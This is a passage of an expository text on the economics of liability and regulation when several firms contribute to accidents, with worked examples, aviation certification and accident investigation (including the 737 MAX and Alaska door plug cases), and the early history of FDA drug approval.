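A regulator that sets a safety standard must decide in advance what firms should do. Liability instead makes firms pay after an accident, which gives them a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has thought of. But when several firms contribute to one accident, each firm's incentive depends on how the courts divide the damages and on whether the other firms can pay.

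### Negligence and strict liability

Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the court's standard, called due care. Shavell's (2005) economic survey, *Liability for Accidents*, describes negligence as the usual rule, with strict liability applied mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

Suppose an accident would do $100 million of harm, and a firm can choose between three levels of testing. The court's standard is basic testing. All the costs are in millions of dollars:

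| Testing | Cost of testing | Chance of accident | Testing plus expected harm (the firm's cost under strict liability) | Firm's cost under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10% | 10 | 10 |
| Basic | 3 | 4% | 7 | 3 |
| Extensive | 8 | 2% | 10 | 8 |

Basic testing is best for society, and the firm chooses it under either rule. But under negligence, the victims bear the remaining $4 million of expected harm, so the firm may sell a product that does more harm than good. If the product brings the firm $5 million before these costs and benefits nobody else, the firm makes $2 million under negligence and sells it. Under strict liability, the firm would lose $2 million, so it would not sell the product.

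Negligence also requires the court to know more. Under strict liability, the court has to measure the harm and establish who caused it. Under negligence, it must also work out how much testing was worthwhile and how much the firm did. If the court demanded extensive testing in this example, the firm would still do only basic testing and pay for any accidents, because that would cost it 7 instead of 8. If courts make unpredictable mistakes about how careful a firm was, firms tend to take too much care to reduce the risk of being found negligent.

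Some kinds of care leave no evidence for a court to examine. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. Similarly, a test log may show that a software company ran a test, but not how hard its engineers thought about what could go wrong. A firm has no reason to make such efforts under negligence, but it does under strict liability, because they reduce the number of accidents it has to pay for.

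### Two firms in a chain

Strict liability works less well when two firms split the damages. In the earlier two-firm example of Holmstrom's theorem, expected harm starts at 3, each unit of effort reduces it by 1, and *e* units of effort cost a firm *e*²/2. If the firms split the damages equally, each makes only 0.5 units of effort, although 1 unit each would be best.

A negligence standard of 1 unit for each firm solves this problem. A firm that meets the standard pays 0.5 for its effort and no damages. If it falls short while the other firm meets the standard, it alone is negligent and pays for all the remaining harm, so its total cost is at least 1.5. If both fall short and split the damages, its cost is at least 0.875. Each firm therefore does better by meeting the standard, whatever the other does.

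This is consistent with Holmstrom's theorem, which applies when nobody can observe the firms' separate efforts, because here the court observes each firm's effort. The victims also bear the remaining expected harm when both firms are careful, so the firms don't have to divide it. That is good for the firms' incentives, but the victims receive no compensation.

If the court can verify only the first half unit of each firm's effort, it can't enforce a standard above 0.5. Both firms then choose 0.5, as they would under strict liability with equal shares. Strict liability works when one firm causes the harm and its care is hidden, and negligence works when several firms cause it and their care is visible, but neither works well when several firms cause it and their care is hidden.

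Making each firm pay in full for the additional harm it causes would still work, as it did in the earlier example. *Joint Tortfeasors* (Kornhauser and Revesz, 1998) describes a proposed liability rule of this kind. But the firms together could pay more than the victim loses, which might make the product too expensive to sell.

### How courts divide the bill

Courts and legislatures have developed several rules for accidents with more than one possible defendant:

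| Rule | Who pays |
|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | The victim can collect the whole loss from any liable firm |
| Several-only liability | The victim can collect from each liable firm only that firm's share |
| Contribution | A firm that has paid more than its share can recover the excess from other liable firms |
| Component-parts doctrine | The supplier of a sound part usually pays nothing if the finished product is dangerous |
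| Market-share liability | Each maker pays in proportion to its sales when nobody can tell whose product did the harm |

Joint and several liability stops a careless firm from leaving part of the bill with a careful one. In the two-firm example, suppose courts award damages only for the harm that proper care would have prevented. If one firm puts in its full unit of effort and the other puts in half a unit, expected harm rises by 0.5. Under joint and several liability, the careless firm pays the whole 0.5 plus 0.125 for its effort, a total of 0.625. Proper care would cost it only 0.5, so it would rather take proper care.

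Under several-only liability with equal shares, a careless firm pays only half of the harm it adds. Its total cost is 0.375, so it prefers to be careless. The victim can't collect the other half from the careful firm, which has done nothing wrong. Kornhauser and Revesz find the same problem in a model of two firms that dump waste at one landfill.

**Contribution** does little to weaken the incentive to take care under negligence, because a firm that was the only careless one cannot recover from anyone else. Under strict liability, it brings back free-riding. Even a firm that pays the victim in full can recover part of the money from the other firm, so each again ignores part of the harm it causes.

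Joint and several liability can also make cases harder to settle. Kornhauser and Revesz consider a $100 claim against two equally responsible firms, with a 50% chance of winning against each. Under several-only liability, the victim can expect $50 on average. Under joint and several liability, the victim can expect $75 if the two chances are independent, because winning against either firm is enough to recover everything. A firm that settles gives up the chance that the other will lose alone and pay, which discourages settlement. If the victim would either win both cases or lose both, the rule can encourage settlement instead.

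The component-parts doctrine protects a supplier unless its part was itself defective or the way it was built into the product caused the harm. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, explain the rationale, which is that a company selling a material to many industries can't be expected to know the dangers of every use. The doctrine can reduce free-riding by leaving one firm, usually the assembler, responsible for the finished product. But it gives the supplier little reason to help prevent dangers that arise only when parts work together, even if it could do so cheaply.

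**Market-share liability** comes from *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). The plaintiff blamed her cancer on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy to prevent miscarriage, but could not tell which of its many makers had sold it. Courts traditionally require a probability above 50% that a particular defendant caused the harm, so if five firms had equal sales, all five would escape liability. The California Supreme Court instead allowed claims against makers that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay in proportion to its sales unless it proved that it could not have made the drug the mother took.

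Market-share liability stops firms from escaping payment because nobody can prove which of them caused the harm, but it can discourage them from making a safer product than their competitors. Suppose five firms with equal sales each cause 10 units of harm, so each pays 10. If one firm makes its product twice as safe, total harm falls from 50 to 45 and that firm pays a fifth of it, or 9. The firm saves only 1 by preventing 5 units of harm. If it had halved its sales instead, its payment would have fallen to 5. Market-share liability therefore suits identical products better than products with very different safety records. Shavell notes that courts could correct for these differences if they knew how risky each firm's product was, but they often don't know.

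### Firms that cannot pay

A firm is judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages a court could award. Suppose the firm in the testing example has only $40 million. Under strict liability, skipping the tests costs it an average of $4 million (10% of $40 million). Basic testing costs $3 million plus 4% of $40 million, or $4.6 million, so the firm doesn't test. Under negligence, basic testing costs only $3 million and frees the firm from liability, so it tests. But if the firm had only $20 million, it would skip the tests under either rule.

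Joint and several liability lets victims collect from a richer firm in the chain, which may then take more care itself or supervise its partner. But the extra liability can also make that firm careless, which Kornhauser and Revesz call a "domino" effect. Suppose firm A has no money and takes no care. The harm is 100 if firm B is also careless and 60 if B is careful. Care costs B 15 in delayed sales.

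Neither full liability nor several-only liability is always better at getting a firm to take care. If firm B has plenty of money and must pay for the whole harm, it loses 75 if it takes care, including 15 for the care itself, and 100 if it doesn't, so it takes care. If B has only 70, it would lose 70 by being careless and 75 by being careful, so it doesn't take care. Under several-only liability with equal shares, B would lose 45 with care and 50 without, so it would take care. But if care cost 30 instead of 15, a rich firm B would take care only if it had to pay for the whole harm.

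Shavell discusses several other remedies. Courts can make a large contractor pay for its subcontractor's accidents, which is most effective if the contractor can control how the subcontractor works. Governments can require firms to have a minimum amount of money, although this may exclude small firms whose products are worth the risk. They can also require insurance, which helps if the insurer can observe how careful the firm is and adjust the premium. Otherwise, insurance may make the firm less careful.

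The government could also charge firms for the risk before an accident happens. In the testing example, a firm with $20 million couldn't pay for a $100 million accident, but it could pay a charge equal to the expected harm, which is $10 million without testing or $4 million with basic testing. It would then choose to test. This approach is difficult because the government has to estimate the risk in advance.

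### Four conditions for choosing liability or regulation

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four conditions that determine whether liability or regulation is likely to work better. They are useful for comparing industries as different as aviation and software:

| Condition | Liability is stronger if | Regulation is stronger if |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | Firms know more than the government about the danger and how to reduce it | The government knows at least as much |
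| Ability to pay | The firm could pay for the harm it might cause | The harm could exceed what the firm has |
| Likelihood of a lawsuit | Victims notice the harm, can trace it and have reason to sue | The harm is hard to notice or trace, or too small for each victim to sue |
| Administrative cost | Accidents are rare, so there are few cases | Inspectors can check compliance cheaply, or lawsuits would be constant |

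The third condition can fail even when prevention is cheap. In one of Shavell's examples, a firm could spend $1 to reduce the chance of a $100 loss from 100% to 1%. If suing costs the victim $200, the victim doesn't sue and the firm doesn't spend the dollar. When firms sometimes escape liability, courts can raise damages to compensate. If a firm is held liable for only one in four of its accidents, it would need to pay four times the harm each time. But higher damages are also more likely to bankrupt the firm, which makes the second condition more likely to fail.

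In the same case, some conditions often favor liability and others regulation. A drug company, for example, may know more than its regulator about a new medicine but be unable to pay for a disaster. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, found that using both is generally better than choosing one, because regulators lack information and some firms escape lawsuits or can't pay. The conditions may also differ between firms in a supply chain. The firm that knows most about a danger may be a start-up with no money, while the richest firm may know very little about how customers use its product.

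### Small aircraft after 1994

Users can prevent some accidents too, and they have less reason to do so if a manufacturer will compensate them. This effect is usually hard to measure because a change in the law also affects how manufacturers design their products. The General Aviation Revitalization Act, an American law passed in 1994, largely avoided this problem by ending manufacturers' liability for aircraft that had fewer than 20 seats and were more than 18 years old. Manufacturers could not redesign planes they had already built, so a change in those planes' accidents after the law would probably reflect how owners and pilots behaved.

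Helland and Tabarrok's *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012) found that an aircraft became less likely to have an accident when its manufacturer was no longer liable. Tabarrok's Marginal Revolution blog post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013) reports a fall of about 13.6%. An earlier version of the study, Helland and Tabarrok (2008), describes the method in detail and gives a slightly smaller estimate.

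The 2008 version followed a sample of 20,000 aircraft between 1982 and 2003. It compared aircraft on either side of the age limit before and after the law, allowing for the model, the year of manufacture and the general effect of age. The annual chance of an accident fell by about 11%, from a base of 0.74%. A separate test using only planes that reached 18 after the law passed gave nearly the same result. When the researchers pretended the law had passed in 1987, they found no significant effect. Comparing only 17- and 19-year-old planes suggested a fall of about 15%, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance.

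Owners and pilots also changed their behaviour. Pilots became more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. The share of planes in active use fell by about 5%, and night flying, which is more dangerous and was already uncommon, fell by about two thirds. Part of the safety gain therefore came from people flying less, which meant losing some of the benefits of flying.

These results are good evidence of moral hazard among users who had a lot of control over accidents. They don't show that manufacturers would design safe planes without liability, because the old planes' designs were already fixed and manufacturers were still liable for newer ones. The results also apply poorly to victims who can do little to protect themselves, such as patients whose doctors use faulty software.

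Although liability is meant to encourage safer products, it may also have made flying more dangerous by reducing sales of newer, safer planes. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, found that manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986. They attribute a 90% fall in sales of new small aircraft to this increase. Owners kept flying older planes, and Nelson and Drews estimate that this raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000.

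### Medical implants and their suppliers

Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw implants in the 1980s. Its implants began to break up inside patients, and it went bankrupt in June 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of polymer for each implant. Galasso and Luo report that DuPont faced 651 lawsuits, involving 1,605 patients and their spouses. It won every case that went to trial, but this took ten years and cost more than $40 million. DuPont's total revenue from the jaw implants had been a few thousand dollars.

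The component-parts doctrine had therefore protected DuPont from damages but not from the cost of defending itself. In 1993 DuPont told customers that it would stop supplying materials for permanent implants. Other large suppliers also left, partly because of similar lawsuits over breast implants. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many of those that stayed demanded indemnities, along with proof that the buyer had enough insurance and assets to honour them.

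Galasso and Luo studied how this affected the development of other implants, such as heart valves and pacemakers. They compared American patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others. The decline began immediately and grew as more suppliers left. Implant patents by American companies also fell relative to those by foreign companies, which could more easily buy materials elsewhere. A general loss of interest in implants therefore probably doesn't explain the result. The published version, Galasso and Luo (2022), also reports a large fall in implant patents, but no significant effect on the suppliers' own polymer patents.

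In Galasso and Luo's model, a supplier facing a moderate risk of lawsuits raises its price and keeps selling. If the expected cost of liability exceeds what any customer would pay for the material, the supplier leaves the market. It loses little by leaving if it earns most of its money elsewhere. Holding a rich supplier liable can therefore lead it to abandon a risky use of its product instead of making that use safer, especially if it knows little about the use. Galasso and Luo suggest that the same could happen in AI, where many small companies depend on large suppliers.

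In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which protected material suppliers that took no part in designing or making the implants. Implant patents began to recover four or five years later. The evidence that the law caused this recovery is weaker than the evidence for the original decline, because the researchers did not try to measure the law's effect precisely. They estimated that the missing devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year, but the estimate leaves out any benefit to patients who avoided dangerous implants.

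Other evidence is more favourable to liability. Galasso and Luo cite two earlier studies, one of them their own, in which more liability was associated with more research spending or more patents on average. Their 2026 paper, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, found that lawsuits over medical devices did not slow companies' patenting and appeared to lead them to develop safer devices. The threat of lawsuits may therefore do more good when it falls on the company that designs the device than on a distant supplier.

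### Is product liability worth its cost?

Product liability makes manufacturers pay for harm to their customers from a defective design, a manufacturing fault or a missing warning. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue that this liability is often not worth its cost for widely sold products. Companies already have reason to make these products safe, because customers avoid dangerous ones and regulators watch the products closely, so only the extra safety that liability adds should count in its favour.

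Evidence from three industries shows little sign that liability made products safer. Small-aircraft makers spent about nine times as much on liability in 1986 as in 1976, but the fatal accident rate did not fall any faster. A study of car deaths between 1950 and 1988 found that liability had essentially no effect. Lawsuits over a common childhood vaccine rose from about 2 a year in the late 1970s to 217 a year in the mid-1980s, while the vaccine stayed essentially the same.

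Liability also compensates victims, though many have insurance that would cover part of their loss anyway. By raising prices, liability can discourage people from buying dangerous products, but this is useful only if buyers misjudge the danger or expect an insurer to cover their losses. Polinsky and Shavell weigh these benefits against the legal costs, on which the two sides together spend an average of more than a dollar for every dollar that victims receive.

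Replying in the same journal, Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) objected to the habit of dismissing product liability as second-rate regulation or insurance. They argued that it also gives injured people a right to hold a company to account, which matters even if a lawsuit prevents no future accidents. They thought the evidence was much too thin to show that liability adds little to safety.

Polinsky and Shavell acknowledged that their research was limited, left fairness out of their analysis and said they were not calling for immediate changes to the law. The three industries may also have had unusually strong regulation and unusually attentive customers. Many other things affect accident rates, so a modest benefit from liability could be hard to detect. Lawsuits can also alert customers and regulators to dangers. According to the car study, liability was not necessary for any of the safety improvements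 in five case studies, but it might have brought some of them about sooner.

Better accident statistics could not settle the disagreement about fairness. On safety, Polinsky and Shavell's own argument supports liability when customers are badly informed and regulation is weak, as is often the case for a clinic buying an AI scribe.

Polinsky and Shavell's case against product liability also doesn't extend to people who never bought the product. A fisherman who loses his catch to an oil spill can't punish the company by taking his business elsewhere, and neither can a hospital that hackers attack with the help of an AI model it never bought. They think the case for liability is stronger for such victims, because the company's sales may not suffer when it harms them.

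## Certification, supplier control and accident investigation in aviation

After a plane crash, victims can sue the airline and the manufacturer. Governments also check an airliner's design, its factory and each finished aircraft before it carries passengers, and they investigate accidents to prevent future ones. An airliner contains parts from many companies, so the rules have to deal with safety work that one company does and another can't see.

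### Three certificates

In the United States, an airliner needs three approvals from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation:

| Approval | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Type certificate | The design |
| Production certificate | The manufacturer's ability to build copies of that design |
| Airworthiness certificate | One particular aircraft |

The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) describes seven phases leading to the first two. The manufacturer presents the aircraft, and the FAA decides which rules apply to it. If the design has a feature the existing rules did not anticipate, the FAA can add special conditions. The manufacturer then proposes how to show that the design meets each rule, such as by a test or a simulation, and the FAA decides whether the proposal is sound. FAA staff later inspect the prototypes and the factory and oversee the flight tests.

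The third certificate, for airworthiness, takes much less work to get. The eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* allows a company with a production certificate to get an airworthiness certificate for each new aircraft without further proof, although the FAA may still inspect the aircraft. The FAA therefore relies mainly on the manufacturer's own quality system.

Even after the sale, the manufacturer must tell the FAA within 24 hours if it determines that a defect has caused a fire, an engine failure or one of several other listed problems. The FAA can then order every owner of that model to correct the fault.

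### Who answers for a supplier's part

A company that holds a production certificate must ensure that every part matches the approved design, including parts from its suppliers' suppliers. The FAA's *Production Under 14 CFR Part 21, Subparts F, G, K, and O* (2015), a guide for manufacturers, explains that they cannot delegate this responsibility. The FAA may inspect suppliers, but it does not approve them, and a manufacturer cannot rely on the FAA's inspections in place of its own.

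This rule gives the manufacturer a reason to find out how careful its suppliers are, because it can't excuse a bad part by blaming the company that made it. But responsibility alone would not reveal a skipped test. The regulations and the guide therefore also describe ways to see the supplier's work:

- The manufacturer evaluates a supplier before buying from it, preferably at the supplier's factory.
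- It closely examines the first part from a new supplier, a new production line or a new process, and may test that part to destruction.
- It inspects later parts on arrival. If it can't, someone must inspect them at the supplier's factory under a procedure that the FAA has approved.
- It keeps quality records for at least 5 years, or 10 for critical components, and traces parts back to their raw materials.
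- Suppliers must report faulty parts that they have already shipped.
- The manufacturer secures access to factories throughout the chain for itself and the FAA. If a foreign supplier blocks access, the FAA may tell the manufacturer to stop using it.

These rules make it possible to observe much of the effort that Holmstrom's theorem assumes is hidden, but their cost would be hard to justify for a cheaper or less dangerous product.

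Aviation rules make it harder for a supplier to leave safety work to the final manufacturer, as the upstream developer does in the model by Laufer and colleagues. The manufacturer has to pass its requirements on to its suppliers, and engines and propellers need their own type certificates. Aviation therefore has safety standards at more than one level of the supply chain.

However, most of these checks only establish that a part matches the approved design, so they would not reveal that the design itself is dangerous.

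### Investigating accidents

Knowing the cause of a crash helps every airline that flies the same aircraft, so a published investigation is a public good. The companies involved may prefer not to disclose the cause, and a regulator that approved the aircraft may not want to examine its own decisions.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation accidents in the United States but cannot write or enforce aviation rules. It began in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation, which also contains the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Congress made the NTSB fully independent in 1975, so it can criticise the FAA without criticising its own department.

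Most other countries follow the same standard, Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. Annex 13 normally makes the country where an accident happened responsible for investigating it. The investigation's only purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability.

American law also bars the use of the NTSB's conclusions about the cause of an accident in lawsuits for damages. Victims of airliner accidents can still sue, since the 1994 law that ended liability for old small aircraft does not cover airliners. They can use facts the investigators collected, but they need their own experts to prove the cause. This makes lawsuits more expensive, but it gives manufacturers and airlines less reason to dispute the NTSB's conclusions. The NTSB needs their help because their engineers know the aircraft best.

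The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), found that countries completed only 63% of their investigation reports on accidents between 2019 and 2023 in line with the treaty. The figure was 81% in Russia and its neighbours and 19% in Africa. Free-riding may partly explain the shortfall, because one country pays for an investigation that helps airlines everywhere, but some countries also lack trained investigators.

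### Why crews and companies report mistakes

Crashes are too rare to reveal every danger, so the industry also needs to hear about near misses. In December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. According to NASA (2021), pilots at another airline had already warned their company about the problem, but it had no system for telling other airlines.

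The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975. It received no reports in its first six months, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The airline pilots' union explained that the FAA could not receive the reports itself, presumably because it could also punish the pilots who sent them.

NASA took over as the neutral recipient of reports when it began operating the Aviation Safety Reporting System on 15 April 1976. NASA's *CALLBACK* lists the system's four principles: reporting is voluntary, confidential and non-punitive, and the system is independent of the FAA's enforcement staff. Pilots, mechanics, cabin crew and air traffic controllers can use it. NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* puts the total at more than two million reports.

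Crews have a selfish reason to report their mistakes. If a pilot breaks a rule by accident and reports it to NASA within ten days, the FAA will normally waive any penalty, even if it learns of the mistake from someone else. The waiver does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, and pilots can't use it if the FAA has found them in violation within the previous five years. Pilots also share the danger with their passengers, so they have a more direct interest in safety than most employees have in the safety of their company's product.

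Companies have more mixed incentives to report safety problems, although the law requires manufacturers to report serious defects. An airline benefits from hearing about other airlines' near misses but could lose customers by publicizing its own. NASA removes names from near-miss reports before publishing them, so others can learn from them without embarrassing the airline involved. The reports can't be used to measure how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many people chose not to report it.

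### How much safer flying has become

MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* reports estimates by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the risk that a passenger dies on a commercial flight anywhere in the world:

| Period | Risk of death per boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
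| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The rate of fatal accidents fell too. *80 Years of Aviation Safety* (Werfelman, 2025) cites Boeing figures showing that in the early years of jet travel the rate fell from more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959 to fewer than 5 in 1969. IATA, which also counts turboprops, puts the rate at one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* gives a ten-year average for jets of 0.09 per million flights, or about one in 11 million.

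IATA counted eight fatal accidents and 394 deaths on board in 2025, above the five-year averages of six and 198. Most of the deaths came from the crash of Air India Flight 171, a Boeing 787, which killed 241 people on board. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) leaves this crash out because an international group had not yet classified it. The summary counts only 67 deaths on board for the year, and its finding that the fatal accident rate fell by 60% between the last two decades also excludes the crash.

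These figures don't show how much of the improvement came from certification or investigation. The steep fall in the 1960s came before the NTSB's full independence and NASA's reporting system, so neither can explain it. Barnett credits technology, training and the work of agencies such as the FAA and the NTSB. Airbus finds that the newest generation of jets has about a third of the previous generation's fatal accident rate, although newer aircraft may also fly for better-run airlines.

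Barnett and Reig Torra also found that the risk per boarding in 2018–2022 was 36.5 times as high in the most dangerous group of countries as in the safest. Airlines in both groups fly many of the same models, so the difference probably has more to do with maintenance, training, airports and local regulators than with design approval.

### The 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX showed how approval of a design can fail. A Lion Air crash in October 2018 killed 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines crash less than five months later killed 157 (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020). In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly.

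Boeing presented the MAX as a new version of an older aircraft. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020) notes that it was the twelfth version derived from the 737, and that the FAA approved it by amending the existing type certificate. Amending a certificate saves work when most of the design has a long safety record, but it makes it easier to overlook how a new part might change how the whole aircraft behaves.

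The FAA also delegates some certification work to manufacturers, under a programme that Congress requires, so Boeing employees checked parts of Boeing's design on the FAA's behalf. A regulator with limited staff has good reason to delegate, since the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft better. But this creates another form of moral hazard, because the people who are supposed to report problems to the FAA work for the company that would have to pay to fix them.

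After an 18-month investigation, the House committee's Democratic staff wrote a report that blamed both Boeing and the FAA. The committee's summary, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), criticises faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* adds that FAA managers sometimes overruled their own technical experts. The report's most troubling finding was that the aircraft had met the FAA's requirements. The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, told Good Morning America that it "was compliant and not safe".

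Congress changed the law in December 2020. The FAA still delegates certification work to manufacturers' employees, but it now has a say in which employees do it, and manufacturers must disclose more about software that can move the flight controls by itself. A 2024 amendment to the certification rules requires most holders of production certificates to run a safety management system, a formal process for finding hazards and reducing them before they cause an accident.

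### The missing bolts

Minutes after take-off on 5 January 2024, a door plug, the panel that filled an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries and that the pilots landed safely.

Spirit AeroSystems had built the fuselage in Kansas and sent it by rail to Boeing's factory near Seattle. Boeing's inspection on arrival found badly installed rivets, according to AirlineGeeks' *NTSB Releases Final Report on Alaska Door Plug Blowout*. Workers had to remove the plug so that Spirit's employees could replace the rivets on site, and somebody then put the plug back without the four bolts meant to hold it in place. Investigators never found out who did this, and even one of the bolts could have prevented the accident (Michigan Public, 2025).

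Boeing had procedures for work on door plugs, but they depended on someone recording that the plug had been opened. The NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* explains that nobody filled in the required record, so no inspector checked the plug afterwards. None of the specialists responsible for closing door plugs was working at the time. Good Morning America reports that only one of the 24 people on Boeing's door team had training and previous experience in removing a plug.

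The supplier-control rule partly worked, because Boeing noticed Spirit's bad rivets. The critical error came later, during the repair in Boeing's own factory, and the NTSB named Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight as the probable cause. Boeing completed its purchase of most of Spirit in December 2025. That may make repairs easier to coordinate, but Boeing could still fail to notice a missing bolt if employees don't record their work.

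The NTSB also criticised the FAA. Its chair, Jennifer Homendy, called the FAA the last barrier of defence and said the problems should have been evident to it, according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB finds systemic failures with FAA, Boeing led to Alaska Airlines door*. FLYING's *NTSB Releases Final Report on Alaska Door Plug Failure* reports that the board recommended closer FAA surveillance, better training and tracking of removed parts at Boeing, and a redesigned plug for new and existing aircraft.

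In May 2026 the FAA issued instructions to its inspectors, *Certificate Management of Production Approval Holders* (2026). Inspectors must now review findings from several past audits together and decide whether a problem is isolated or part of a pattern. They must also pay more attention to suppliers further up the supply chain and write a plan for each audit. For manufacturers in the highest-risk group, the minimum is 18 audits a year at sites that make aircraft or parts, plus a full audit of the quality system every two years.

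These changes address the failure Homendy described, in which the FAA did not act on existing warning signs. It is too early to know whether the changes work. An audit can miss a job that is done in one day and leaves no record, so the instructions would probably help more by revealing habitually poor record-keeping than by catching another missing bolt.

### What a crash does to rival airlines

If passengers blame the whole industry for a crash, airlines share a reputation and each has a reason to care about its rivals' safety. If passengers simply switch airlines, rivals profit from the crash. Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998), in *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes*, used share prices to look for both effects. They measured how far each rival's routes overlapped with those of the airline that crashed, then in effect estimated

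unusual change in a rival's share price = *a* + *b* × overlap.

The "unusual" change is the part that market-wide movements don't explain. A negative *a* means that a crash hurts even airlines that don't compete with the one involved, while a positive *b* means that closer competitors gain customers. For example, if *a* were −1% and *b* were 2%, an airline with no overlap would lose 1%, one with complete overlap would gain 1%, and one with half its routes in common would break even. Bosch and colleagues found evidence of both effects.

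Ho, Qiu and Tang (2013), in *Do airlines always suffer from crashes?*, found that rivals' share prices fell after crashes with many deaths but rose after crashes with few. Airlines therefore seem to share an interest in preventing major disasters, but have a weaker interest, or none, in preventing a rival's smaller accidents. This may help explain why governments had to create the systems for sharing safety information.

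A crash can also hurt companies elsewhere in the supply chain. *The effects of negative reputational contagion on international airlines* found links between Boeing's share price and the share prices of airlines with large 737 MAX orders, especially after the second crash. Those airlines had a financial reason to care how Boeing designed the aircraft, but they could not easily check the design themselves.

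Share prices are imperfect evidence about reputation, because rivals' shares could fall after a major crash even if passengers blamed only one airline. Investors may expect the crash to bring higher insurance costs or stricter rules for every airline. Whether the fall reflects lost reputation or these expected costs, rivals would have a reason to prevent the crash.

### What the system depends on

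Few companies make large jets. By Boeing's count, it made 14,031 of the 30,660 in service at the end of 2025, or about 46%. The FAA can audit one company many times a year because it doesn't have to audit thousands. But it also depends on that company's engineers for information and can't shut the company down without disrupting air travel.

Accidents are also hard to hide. A crashed airliner leaves wreckage, flight recorders and a list of the people on board, so investigators can often work out which part or decision caused the crash. The missing bolts might have gone unnoticed for much longer if the plug had stayed in place.

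Aircraft designs change slowly, so a lesson from one plane usually applies to hundreds of others, and regulators have years to find and correct faults. The 737 MAX was dangerous partly because the FAA treated a design with important new software as a modest change to a familiar one.

Passengers who fear crashes can avoid an airline after a disaster, even though they can't judge the quality of a rivet, and airlines can put pressure on manufacturers. This pressure reinforces the law, especially for the large accidents that hurt the whole industry.

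Finally, countries recognise one another's certificates. *Certification of Aircraft, Design and Production* describes how the European regulator, EASA, reviews and accepts FAA approvals of American aircraft, and the FAA does the same for European ones. A manufacturer that wants to sell worldwide therefore can't escape strict rules by moving to a lenient country, and it doesn't have to repeat the whole certification process in each country. But each regulator can free-ride on the work of the one that certified the aircraft first. Many countries had accepted the FAA's approval of the 737 MAX, and after the second crash China and the European Union grounded it before the United States did.

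## Approval before sale in the pharmaceutical industry

Drug companies, like aircraft makers, need a regulator's approval before they can sell a new product. But engineers can calculate much of how a wing will perform, while nobody can tell from a molecule's structure alone whether it will be safe and effective. Companies have to test it on people, which takes years, and most drugs tested this way fail.

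### How disasters moved the burden of proof

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, as a liquid. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that the company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. The product, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people, many of them children with sore throats. A few simple animal tests would have revealed the danger, and medical journals had already reported that the solvent could damage the kidneys.

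American law did not require safety tests, and selling a toxic drug was not a crime. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the product only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it didn't. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no power to recover it. Almost all of the agency's 239 inspectors and chemists searched for the bottles, and they and others recovered about 234 of the 240 gallons.

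The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it. This shifted only part of the burden of proof to companies, because the FDA still had to act to keep a drug off the market. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, by Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, explains that a company could start selling if the FDA did not reject its drug within 60 days.

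Thalidomide was a sedative that pregnant women took for morning sickness. Clarke's *50 Years Ago* reports that Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved it when an application reached Frances Kelsey, a newly hired FDA medical officer. Kelsey refused to approve it. The drug caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide, but few in the United States. Even so, about 20,000 American patients took it in an unregulated clinical trial, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*.

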